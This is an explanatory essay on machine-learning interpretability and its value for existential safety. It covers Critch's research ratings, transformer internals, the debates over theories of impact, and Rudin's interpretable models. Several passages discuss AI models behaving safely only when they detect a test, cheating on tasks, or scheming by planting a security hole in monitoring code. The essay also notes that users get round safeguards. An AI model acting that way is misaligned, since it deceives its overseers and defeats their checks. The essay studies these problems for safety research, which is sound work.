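# Interpretability in machine learning and its value for existential safety

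## What interpretability and existential safety mean

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the reasoning and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because engineers don't write the rules a neural network follows. They set up a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its task well, which leaves them with very little idea of how it works. A programmer who writes tax software, by contrast, can explain why it returned a given figure because she wrote the rule behind it.

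People want that understanding for ordinary reasons, such as fixing bugs or telling a customer why a bank refused a loan. Some researchers want it because they think AI could one day kill everyone, or do something about as bad, and that people who can see how a system reaches its decisions have a better chance of preventing this.

### Existential safety, safety and alignment

That goal is called existential safety. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, defined it as keeping AI from creating risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance. (The same essay rated interpretability 8 out of 10 for its helpfulness to this goal.) The definition includes disasters that people survive, if they are bad enough. A few months earlier, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human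 Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had considered only extinction, arguing that it is more concrete and that nearly everyone agrees it matters.

AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, including the risk that a self-driving car hits a cyclist. Existential safety is an extreme special case, and progress on more ordinary risks may or may not carry over to it. Critch and Krueger warn that a technique which works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security. This warning applies equally to interpretability tools.

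Alignment is a different concept. Critch uses the word for getting an AI system to do what some person or institution wants, and he distinguishes "intent alignment", where the system tries to do this, from "impact alignment", where it succeeds. An assistant that tries to book the right flight but books the wrong one has only intent alignment. Discussions of both kinds usually consider one person and one system, and Critch attributed about half his motivation for the essay to the worry that this leaves too much out. Many companies and governments will each run many AI systems, and even if every system does what its owner asks, the combined result could be a catastrophe that no owner asked for, much as factories that all work as designed can together poison a river.

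In the comments on Critch's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed how much weight Critch puts on this. He argued that alignment is directly useful, because if highly competent systems might pursue things nobody wants, developers who can control what their systems pursue have reduced the danger. Daniel Filan, also commenting, suggested that on such a view alignment is necessary but not sufficient for existential safety. The disagreement is mostly about the relative size of the risks and doesn't affect the definitions.

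### Transparent, explainable and interpretable systems

Three words for understanding a machine come up constantly, and Critch separates them as follows.

A system is *transparent* if people can easily observe and track the important quantities inside it. A car's dashboard makes the engine transparent by showing the driver its temperature and revs, even if the driver knows nothing about combustion.

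A system is *explainable* if someone can produce a useful explanation of its reasoning after the fact. Suppose a bank's complicated scoring program rejects a loan application. An analyst reruns the application with different incomes and debts, and reports that the debts were the deciding factor.

A system is *interpretable*, in Critch's narrow sense, if its reasoning already has a structure that people can follow, so an accurate explanation requires no further engineering. For example, anyone who reads in a bus fare table that children under twelve pay half can see why a child's ticket cost what it did. Critch credits the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as the main advocate of this definition.

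The loan analyst's explanation could be persuasive but wrong, because the analyst only inferred from the outside what the program probably does. The fare table doesn't have this risk, because it is the actual procedure for determining the fare.

Other writers define these terms differently. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) also ties interpretability to systems simple enough to follow unaided, but reserves "explainable" for systems that automatically generate explanations along with their outputs, which would exclude the bank's program and its analyst. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) treats explainability and interpretability as two dimensions of transparency. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) notes that many authors use the terms interchangeably. The research field is called interpretability and covers all three. Most of its practitioners now study large neural networks, which,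 unlike a fare table, are far too complex to follow unaided.

### How a language model computes

Most systems that concern existential safety today are language models built on a design called the transformer. A transformer works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on, the model does arithmetic on these vectors.

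The arithmetic happens in layers. At each position in the text there is a running vector, h, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_next = h + attention(h) + feed-forward(h)

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions. In "the cat slept because it was tired", attention can carry information about "cat" to the position of "it". The feed-forward part works on each position separately and transforms the information accumulated there. (The formula is slightly simplified. In most models the feed-forward part takes its input after attention has made its addition, and both parts rescale their inputs first.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream, and the name is now widely used.

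Because layers only ever add to the vector, the final vector equals the starting vector plus each layer's contribution. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026), a tutorial on that framework, splits this sum further, into contributions from single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and single neurons in the feed-forward part. A researcher can therefore ask what one small component contributed to an answer.

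At the end, the model turns the last position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If "mat", "sofa" and "moon" were the only candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

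### Why nobody can simply read the weights

The numbers that define this arithmetic, called weights, are stored in a file, which anyone can download for many models. But no person chose them. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the model on real text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, works out what small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the outcome as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

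Those mechanisms can be odd, because training keeps whatever lowers the error, whether or not a person would have thought of it. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognized fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and then subtract twelve. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers only worked this out afterwards.

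Every number in a downloaded model is visible, but the model is hardly transparent by Critch's definitions, because nobody can readily tell which numbers are important.

Interpretability researchers usually begin with activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. Activations change from one prompt to the next, while the network's weights stay the same. A neuron is a single unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function to produce its activation. OpenAI notes that most neurons in ordinary networks seem to perform many distinct functions.

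For this reason much of the field works with features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. Take a toy network with two neurons, and suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is in French". We measure the feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results. Activations of (3, 1) give 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the feature is present. Activations of (−4, 3) give −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent, even though both neurons are further from zero than before. Looking at either neuron alone would not reveal this. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and according to the superposition hypothesis they represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap.

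### Two models that pass the same tests

Black-box methods for studying a model use only its inputs and outputs, while white-box methods inspect its weights and activations. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is a black-box method because the reasoning is text the model has produced. OpenAI finds this text currently informative about behaviour like deception, but considers it brittle to rely on it completely.

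Black-box testing takes few resources and catches many faults. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates its weakness with a toy example. A program must cross a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Testers try it on 1,000 layouts, all with blue guardrails around the bridge. Outside the test, guardrails appear only half the time, but the lava is just as deadly. One program avoids the lava everywhere. Another measures the density of guardrails, taking the safe path when it is above 0.9 and a risky shortcut to save steps when it is below. The two programs make the same moves during the test, and testing them on another thousand layouts with guardrails would not distinguish them.

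The program could instead be a language model, and the guardrails could be signs of a safety test. One model always behaves well, while the other does so only when it detects a test.

Santos-Grueiro states this as a theorem. Suppose two models choose every action with the same probabilities in every interaction that a finite test can produce, given whatever clues the test offers. Then any set of results D is equally likely from either model, P₁(D) = P₂(D), and no way of scoring D can tell them apart better than chance. The result holds only if a model that behaves differently outside the test is possible, and Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that it is not a universal impossibility result.

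A model can treat tests differently from real use only if it can tell them apart, which gives a more hopeful bound. If I is the information, in nats (the natural-logarithm unit), that the model's inputs carry about which setting it is in, the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). When I is 0.005, the difference is at most ten percentage points. Very realistic tests would therefore help even if nobody looked inside the model.

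Current models often recognize when they are being tested, a capacity known as evaluation awareness. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. The evidence is mixed on whether this awareness changes what models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt began by saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

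*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports results that fit the two-model story less well. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. Safety tests therefore seem able to mislead even when models don't behave better for the test.

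White-box methods offer another way to tell the two programs on the grid apart. The one that takes shortcuts has to compute the density of guardrails somewhere and choose its path based on the result, and an investigator could in principle find that step. The investigator has to show that this information affects the choice of path, not just that the program detects the guardrails, because the safe program might detect them too without using the information.

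Anthropic has tried to measure something like this for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's internal recognition of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's result that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this recognition changed the model's behaviour.

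## Why interpretability was rated 8 out of 10 for existential safety

In November 2020 Critch scored ten areas of AI research to help people choose what to work on. He had spent two years on the subject while writing ARCHES, but he called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had barely deferred to other researchers. Interpretability's 8 means that one well-informed researcher thought it very useful, and the difference between an 8 and a 7 means little.

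The helpfulness score estimates how much further research in an area would do for existential safety, whoever ends up using the results, so harmful uses count against an area. Educational value is what a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn by working in it. (Critch also scored how neglected each area was.)

| Research area | What its researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Educational value |
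|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Make AI reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to turn many people's preferences into group decisions | 7 | 7 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines work together | 6 | 7 |
| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair by some stated definition | 6 | 5 |
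| Side-effect minimization | Stop AI systems causing unintended harm while they pursue a task | 4 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI systems that interact with each other | 2 | 6 |
| Preference learning | Teach AI systems what people want | 1 | 4 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 |

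Critch gave interpretability a 6 for educational value because some of the research shows that, surprisingly, a system can be interpretable without losing much performance. People who know this can reasonably expect more openness from AI systems and from the institutions that rely on them. Critch gave accountability only a 3 because there was so little technical work to learn from.

Critch also classified each area by the simplest situation it applies to, from a single AI system with no people involved to many people and many systems. He thought situations with more people and systems tended to involve more important problems. Interpretability is an exception because, like preference learning, it needs only one person and one system, yet it ties for the top score. Critch rated it this highly because he expected its benefits to extend well beyond the person inspecting the system.

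### Three routes to safety

Developers who understand a system are less likely to misjudge it. A developer who saw only the test scores of the image models that relied on anglers' fingers to identify fish would have thought the models were recognizing the fish themselves. The same kind of mistake would be much worse if a developer believed that a powerful system would always let people switch it off, when it did so only during tests.

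Interpretability could also let people hold developers to account earlier. Courts and regulators usually act after someone has been hurt, which would be impossible after human extinction. Critch hoped that people could hold systems and their designers responsible for the principles a system embodies, perhaps before those principles cause harm on a large scale. For instance, if an investigator can see that a bank's model marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, a regulator could act before the bank refuses many of them.

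Finally, interpretability could help rival institutions cooperate. Suppose two countries each hand much of their defence to AI systems. If neither can tell whether the other's systems would strike first, both have a reason to prepare for an attack, and neither can easily check that the other is keeping to a treaty. Critch thought that helping with such agreements might be the most important use of interpretability, and he cited game theory research on players who can partly see each other's reasoning. It is also the most demanding use, because each country has to convince its rival as well as itself.

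### Research that makes rules possible

Critch makes a broader argument about how technical research does good. He uses the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on AI developers to cause or avoid some effect on society. His example is Twitter's civic integrity policy, which he sees as a response to pressure from the company's employees and from society.

Lawmakers and professional bodies seldom require something that looks technically impossible. When the method needed to meet a requirement is ten years away, companies can say it can't be done, and may even believe it. That claim is harder to make when the method is only a year away, and nearly impossible to defend once one company has met the requirement.

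Researchers can therefore anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years, make those demands look reasonable by publishing partial solutions, and eventually meet them with methods that work. Critch considered this the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety. He also warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because that would degrade the evidence everyone uses to judge what is feasible.

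For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he wants interpretability to become something like an MRI scan for AI models. But he opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because nobody could yet say what the law should ask companies to do. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. In Critch's view, research has to show that the scans work before a law can require them.

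In the comments on Critch's essay, Critch and Daniel Filan agreed that researchers should support only legitimate regulatory demands. Filan pointed out that established companies sometimes capture their regulators and end up with rules that are lenient on them and strict on newcomers. Critch replied that he valued Europe's data protection law, though imperfect, because it started the process of governments deciding what technology companies may do.

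Koen Holtman, another commenter, doubted that a lack of research was holding back regulation. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of it containing AI. Such a company must document every step of development and quality assurance, and regulators can audit the records and keep the product off the market if they find the process inadequate. Governments could impose the same duties on any developer of powerful AI without any technical advance. Holtman therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did, and put more weight on problems that have no low-tech solution, such as building AI systems that accept correction.

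Holtman is right that governments could start much of their oversight now, without waiting for interpretability. Critch would hardly object, since his own case for accountability compares AI companies with drug companies, which have to follow standard safety protocols and submit to outside audits. But governments might still need interpretability later, because a paper trail records only what the developer did. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even a complete and accurate record of passed tests won't reveal that.

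### Why alignment scored so low

Many readers of the essay worked on alignment, and Critch told them their research was generally unhelpful to existential safety. He rated preference learning, which he treats as part of alignment, 1 out of 10.

One reason is that companies will pay for this work anyway, because advertisers have long wanted to know what people want and products that respond to what their users want sell better. Another is that systems that do what their owners ask are ready for release sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them.

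Critch also expected the worst dangers to come from interactions among many AI systems and their owners. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he said that commercial incentives don't naturally prevent this kind of harm. In a later reply to Christiano, he wrote that giving everyone an obedient AI system increases what each person can do and might only hasten a bad outcome. He wanted systems that fit into society, by which he meant that outsiders can see what a system is doing and can tell that it is beneficial and fair. Without this, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing. On this account, interpretability's top score and preference learning's bottom score both come from his belief that the main danger lies in these interactions.

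Christiano questioned Critch's assumption that companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Under that assumption, research that improves reliability only brings the release date forward, and the product is no safer when it is released. Christiano suggested that companies instead weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might release a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, and be on course for a 5 on each. Research that makes reliability easier to achieve might lead it to release a system with a 7 for reliability and a 3 for speed, which is safer.

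Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. The exchange was about robustness, but his complaint about alignment depends on the same assumption. Neither Critch nor Christiano offered data. Companies released chatbots that still regularly made things up, which seems to fit Christiano's view better.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepted the argument about governance demands but ranked the research areas in nearly the opposite order. He expected most demands to require that AI systems satisfy some property that people can describe only loosely, such as fairness. To comply, developers would naturally work out which behaviours have the property, train the system to prefer them, and then make sure it keeps to them in new situations. This requires something very close to preference learning, followed by robustness,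 the two areas at the bottom of Critch's table. Shah thought this approach could work within a decade for a demand such as that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. A commenter called Nisan similarly argued that better alignment methods would make it reasonable to demand that companies stop releasing products that do things nobody wants.

This objection is strong because it rests on Critch's own test. Critch's best answer is probably that companies will do the work without encouragement, and Shah partly agrees. Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems trying to do the wrong thing at about 10% even if nobody made a special effort to prevent one, mainly because existing incentives are strong. He was also much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the rest.

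Christiano's and Shah's arguments support raising the lowest scores in the table, not lowering interpretability's score of 8. Interpretability would still look valuable but would stand out less.

### The more common technical case

Many researchers value interpretability without sharing Critch's interest in treaties. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2022) listed 19 arguments he had heard for how the field could reduce existential risk. He had in mind mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network and which he was then working on at Anthropic.

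Several of the arguments are that interpretability would improve other safety work. Researchers who can see why a model gave a bad answer can correct the cause sooner. If they can also check a model during training, they can stop early and try again before spending a lot of money. People who grade a model's answers could reward it for reaching them for the right reasons. Interpretability could also uncover a real example of a model that seems aligned but is secretly deceptive, which would persuade sceptics more than theory does and might help people agree to slow down. Under one proposal, called microscope AI, people would train a system on a hard task, study how it does the task, and then do it themselves instead of deploying AI agents.

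Nanda also asked a small discussion group to rate each argument out of 10. Speeding up alignment research came first, followed by auditing a model for deception and auditing it for misalignment in general. Regulation came second to last, and cooperation between rival actors, which Critch thought might matter most, came last. Nanda warned that these were off-the-cuff opinions, and ratings from a handful of people at one meeting are weak evidence. But they show that researchers can agree interpretability is important while having almost opposite reasons for thinking so.

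The group disagreed most about when to use the tools. Nanda preferred to inspect a model after training. He doubted that a model would learn to hide its thoughts, since it gets no feedback on how it represents them, and he feared that training against a tool would teach the model to defeat it. Others wanted to use the tools during training, when they might steer a model away from deception before it became good at deceiving.

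Amodei argues that developers can't reliably predict harmful behaviour in a system whose workings they don't understand, so they struggle to rule it out. They also find it hard to get solid evidence that the danger is real, which may be why some people find the arguments for it compelling and others find them laughable. The same lack of understanding makes misuse hard to prevent. Companies try to stop their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but users find prompts that get round the safeguards, and developers learn about each trick only when someone tries it. If developers could see how the models work internally, they might be able to block such tricks systematically.

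Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan of AI models within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the scan could easily come too late. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. Amodei also hoped that American controls on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

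*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organization FAR AI, provides some evidence of how widely researchers share this enthusiasm. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked which research direction would most reduce existential risk. Six named mechanistic interpretability, more than named any other direction, although two spoke against it. Black-box evaluations and governance work had four supporters each.

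Even the supporters disagreed about how likely it was to succeed. Evan Hubinger found it hard to imagine success without mechanistic interpretability, except by luck, because he thought nothing else could completely rule out deception. Nanda classed it as "big if true". Ajeya Cotra wanted more effort to go into black-box tests, which she thought might provide 85% of what people need. She thought interpretability could provide 100%, but only through breakthroughs that might not come in time. McLean stresses that his sample wasn't representative, and everyone in it already took existential risk from AI seriously to some degree.

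### Whether other methods would do better

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it, at least for large GPT-style models. His main objection is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

One argument for interpretability is that it helps predict what future systems will do. Nanda's example was induction heads, small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form quite suddenly during training, so models may gain other abilities suddenly too. Segerie replies that researchers didn't need to look inside the model to discover this jump, because they could test whether it could copy a random series of tokens. The model failed at first and later succeeded, and interpretability only explained afterwards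 what had changed.

Segerie also thinks it is hopeless to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a model that would help a murderer or to one that spots weapons in luggage. Whether a model is dangerous depends on how its parts work together, just as you can't tell whether a substance is poisonous from a list of its atoms. He adds that researchers had already automatically labeled the neurons of image models, but that this had not changed how anyone makes those models safer in practice.

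A commenter on Segerie's post objected that he had listed alternatives but mostly asserted that they were more valuable. The criticism is fair, because interpretability can be a poor tool for a job and still be the best one available. Nanda stood by his basic point that interpretability could help in many ways. He thought it wiser to keep several of them in mind than to plan everything around one fragile theory.

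The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has taken a better approach by giving up some of the original ambition. It now accepts that its methods are good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. The team doesn't expect interpretability to solve safety alone, and looks for cases where standard techniques fail.

Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code of a monitoring system. Its developers urgently need to know whether it was scheming or merely confused, because each case calls for a very different response. To find out, they only have to explain that one incident. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". This approach largely avoids Segerie's objection to listing features, since nobody has to check them all. Researchers can then test case by case whether interpretability beats simpler methods.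 The team also says that any attempt to improve training by using a model's internals must compete with simply getting better data.

The narrower aim suits some of Critch's hopes better than others. Developers and investigators can use evidence about a single incident, but a government deciding whether to trust a rival's AI systems would want to know that they contain nothing dangerous, which is much closer to universal exoneration.

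### Whether understanding speeds up AI

People who understand how a model works may also find ways to make it more powerful. Segerie considers this a serious drawback. He argues that if researchers could turn GPT-4 into readable code, they could optimize it in many new ways, and AI systems might learn to improve themselves.

Critch expected companies to use interpretability to develop products faster, and said he might lose enthusiasm if all the work came to serve commercial or military goals. Amodei encourages commercial use. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a business advantage from interpretability, particularly in industries that need explanations for decisions, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves.

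Critch lowered alignment's score because it brings powerful systems to market sooner. Interpretability could do the same, which makes his ranking harder to defend. He could reply that interpretability also helps people govern those systems, and that his scores already account for harmful uses. But he doesn't show how much he subtracted for those uses, so a reader who worries more about speed than he does could reasonably rate interpretability below 8.

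McLean asked the people he interviewed about the worry that interpretability research could speed up AI, and many objected that almost any useful safety research could do the same. Cotra compared the situation to cars driving through fog in a landscape full of spikes, with piles of gold along the way and a cliff at the end. If the fog clears, the drivers will go faster to reach the gold, but if it stays, they will hit the spikes or go over the cliff. She opposed work that makes AI more powerful without improving understanding, but she thought work that greatly improves understanding was worth doing even if it sped up AI. McLean had shared the worry, but the interviews convinced him that better understanding is good on average.

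Cotra's comparison assumes that drivers who see the cliff will turn away from it. But they may keep going if each fears that another will get to the gold first. They would then need the kind of agreement that Critch hoped interpretability would make possible.

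## Models built to be understood, and explanations added afterwards

Critch listed seven works on interpretability as especially valuable for existential safety, and Cynthia Rudin wrote or co-wrote four of them. She builds models that people can read directly. They predict things like strokes and re-arrests, which are far from existential risks, but they are the clearest examples of models that are "interpretable" in Critch's narrow sense. They also provide evidence about whether readable models have to perform worse.

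### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A common remedy is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and present it as the explanation. Rudin thinks this is a mistake for high-stakes decisions, such as who gets parole.

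Her main point is that the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the second model matched the first in every case, nobody would need the first. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

Even a very good imitation of a model can give false reasons for its predictions. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest using only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a second model could use race to imitate the first fairly well, and falsely indicate that the first flagged someone for being black. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted its own model, which included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

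Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin argues that complicated models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age. People put up with the drawbacks of models they can't understand because they assume otherwise. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models made a bigger difference, because it let the team find and fix faults in the data.

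### A rule list for predicting re-arrest

Rudin compares COMPAS with this complete model, which predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

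The first rule that fits determines the prediction. A 22-year-old with two prior offences falls under rule 2, while a 40-year-old with the same record reaches rule 4. Anyone can also see what they might object to, such as a 19-year-old man with no prior offences getting the same prediction as a man with ten.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed CORELS to minimize

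(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least half a percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates a limit on how good any completed version of each unfinished list could be. If that limit is worse than the best list found so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every list that begins the same way. Once no lists remain to check, the best one found is provably the best of its kind for the training data.

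Angelino and colleagues then tested lists nearly identical to this one on people whose records the algorithm had not seen. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied between test groups by more than this half-point difference, so the two were about equally accurate. Random forests and several other standard methods did no better.

The result is weaker evidence than it first appears that simple models can compete with complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. All the methods were wrong about a third of the time, so perhaps these data contain little more for a complicated model to find. The comparison with random forests is more relevant to machine learning than the one with COMPAS.

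A readable model can still be unfair. Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly flagged black people more often than white people. When Angelino and colleagues let the algorithm use race, none of the best lists used it. Black people in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6), which could explain the gap. Angelino and colleagues claim that people can debate fairness more easily when they can see the rules, but they don't claim that their lists are fair.

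Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black-box models wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Both proposals fit Critch's argument that research makes rules possible.

### Why a simple model may exist, and how far the idea stretches

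Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such models. For a given set of data, the Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

error(model) ≤ error(best model) + ε

If the best model is wrong 34% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong at most 35% of the time. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. When data is limited, it is often impossible to tell which of many different models is right. Rudin's theory is that a large and varied set probably includes at least one model simple enough to read. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, as they did in Florida.

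The theory is less reassuring for language models, because nobody has found a short list of rules that writes text as well as a large neural network, and there may not be one. The existence of many equally accurate models is also part of the safety problem. For example, only one of the two programs that crossed the lava grid was safe, although their test results were identical.

Images are an intermediate case, because a single pixel means almost nothing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that classifies birds by comparing them with examples. During training, it selects small patches of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it finds the part most similar to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight, adds up the results for each species, and picks the species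 with the highest total. If a bird's head has a similarity of 0.9 to a sparrow prototype with a weight of 2, and its throat has a similarity of 0.6 to another with a weight of 1, the sparrow's total is 2.4.

The network was about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, and its explanation is the sum it actually used to decide. But ordinary neural network layers process the image before the comparison, so only the last part of the computation is readable. A user can see which patches matched, but not why the network treats them as similar.

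### Saliency maps

Most image classifiers have no prototypes, so researchers often explain them afterwards with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to matter most. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, S is the network's score for a class such as "bird", and the gradient is how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. For an image with two pixels and a score of S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is (3, 0.5), so the map shows the first pixel as six times as important as the second. For a real network, software computes the gradient by working backwards from the score through the layers to the pixels, the same method that training uses to adjust weights.

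A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can mislead. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. If the brightness is 2, the gradient is zero and the pixel looks irrelevant, even though blanking it would cut the score from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the total change in brightness. Here the average is 0.5 and the change is 2, which gives 1, the amount the score would fall if the pixel were blanked.

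Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change completely.

Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards, barely changed even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost immediately, but the outline of the bird stayed visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

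In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in a test image, as though the network had recognized it.

A standard edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar pictures. An outline of an object looks like a good explanation because the viewer already knows that the object is what matters.

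*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Even so, a map that looks sensible may still reveal nothing about the network.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image the network uses. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight essentially the same pixels.

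### Language models with most of their connections removed

Rule lists and prototype models cannot write text such as an email, so researchers have tried to train language models in ways that make their internal workings simpler.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero, to make the models easier to understand. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has very few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

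They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. To test whether a component was needed, they froze it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

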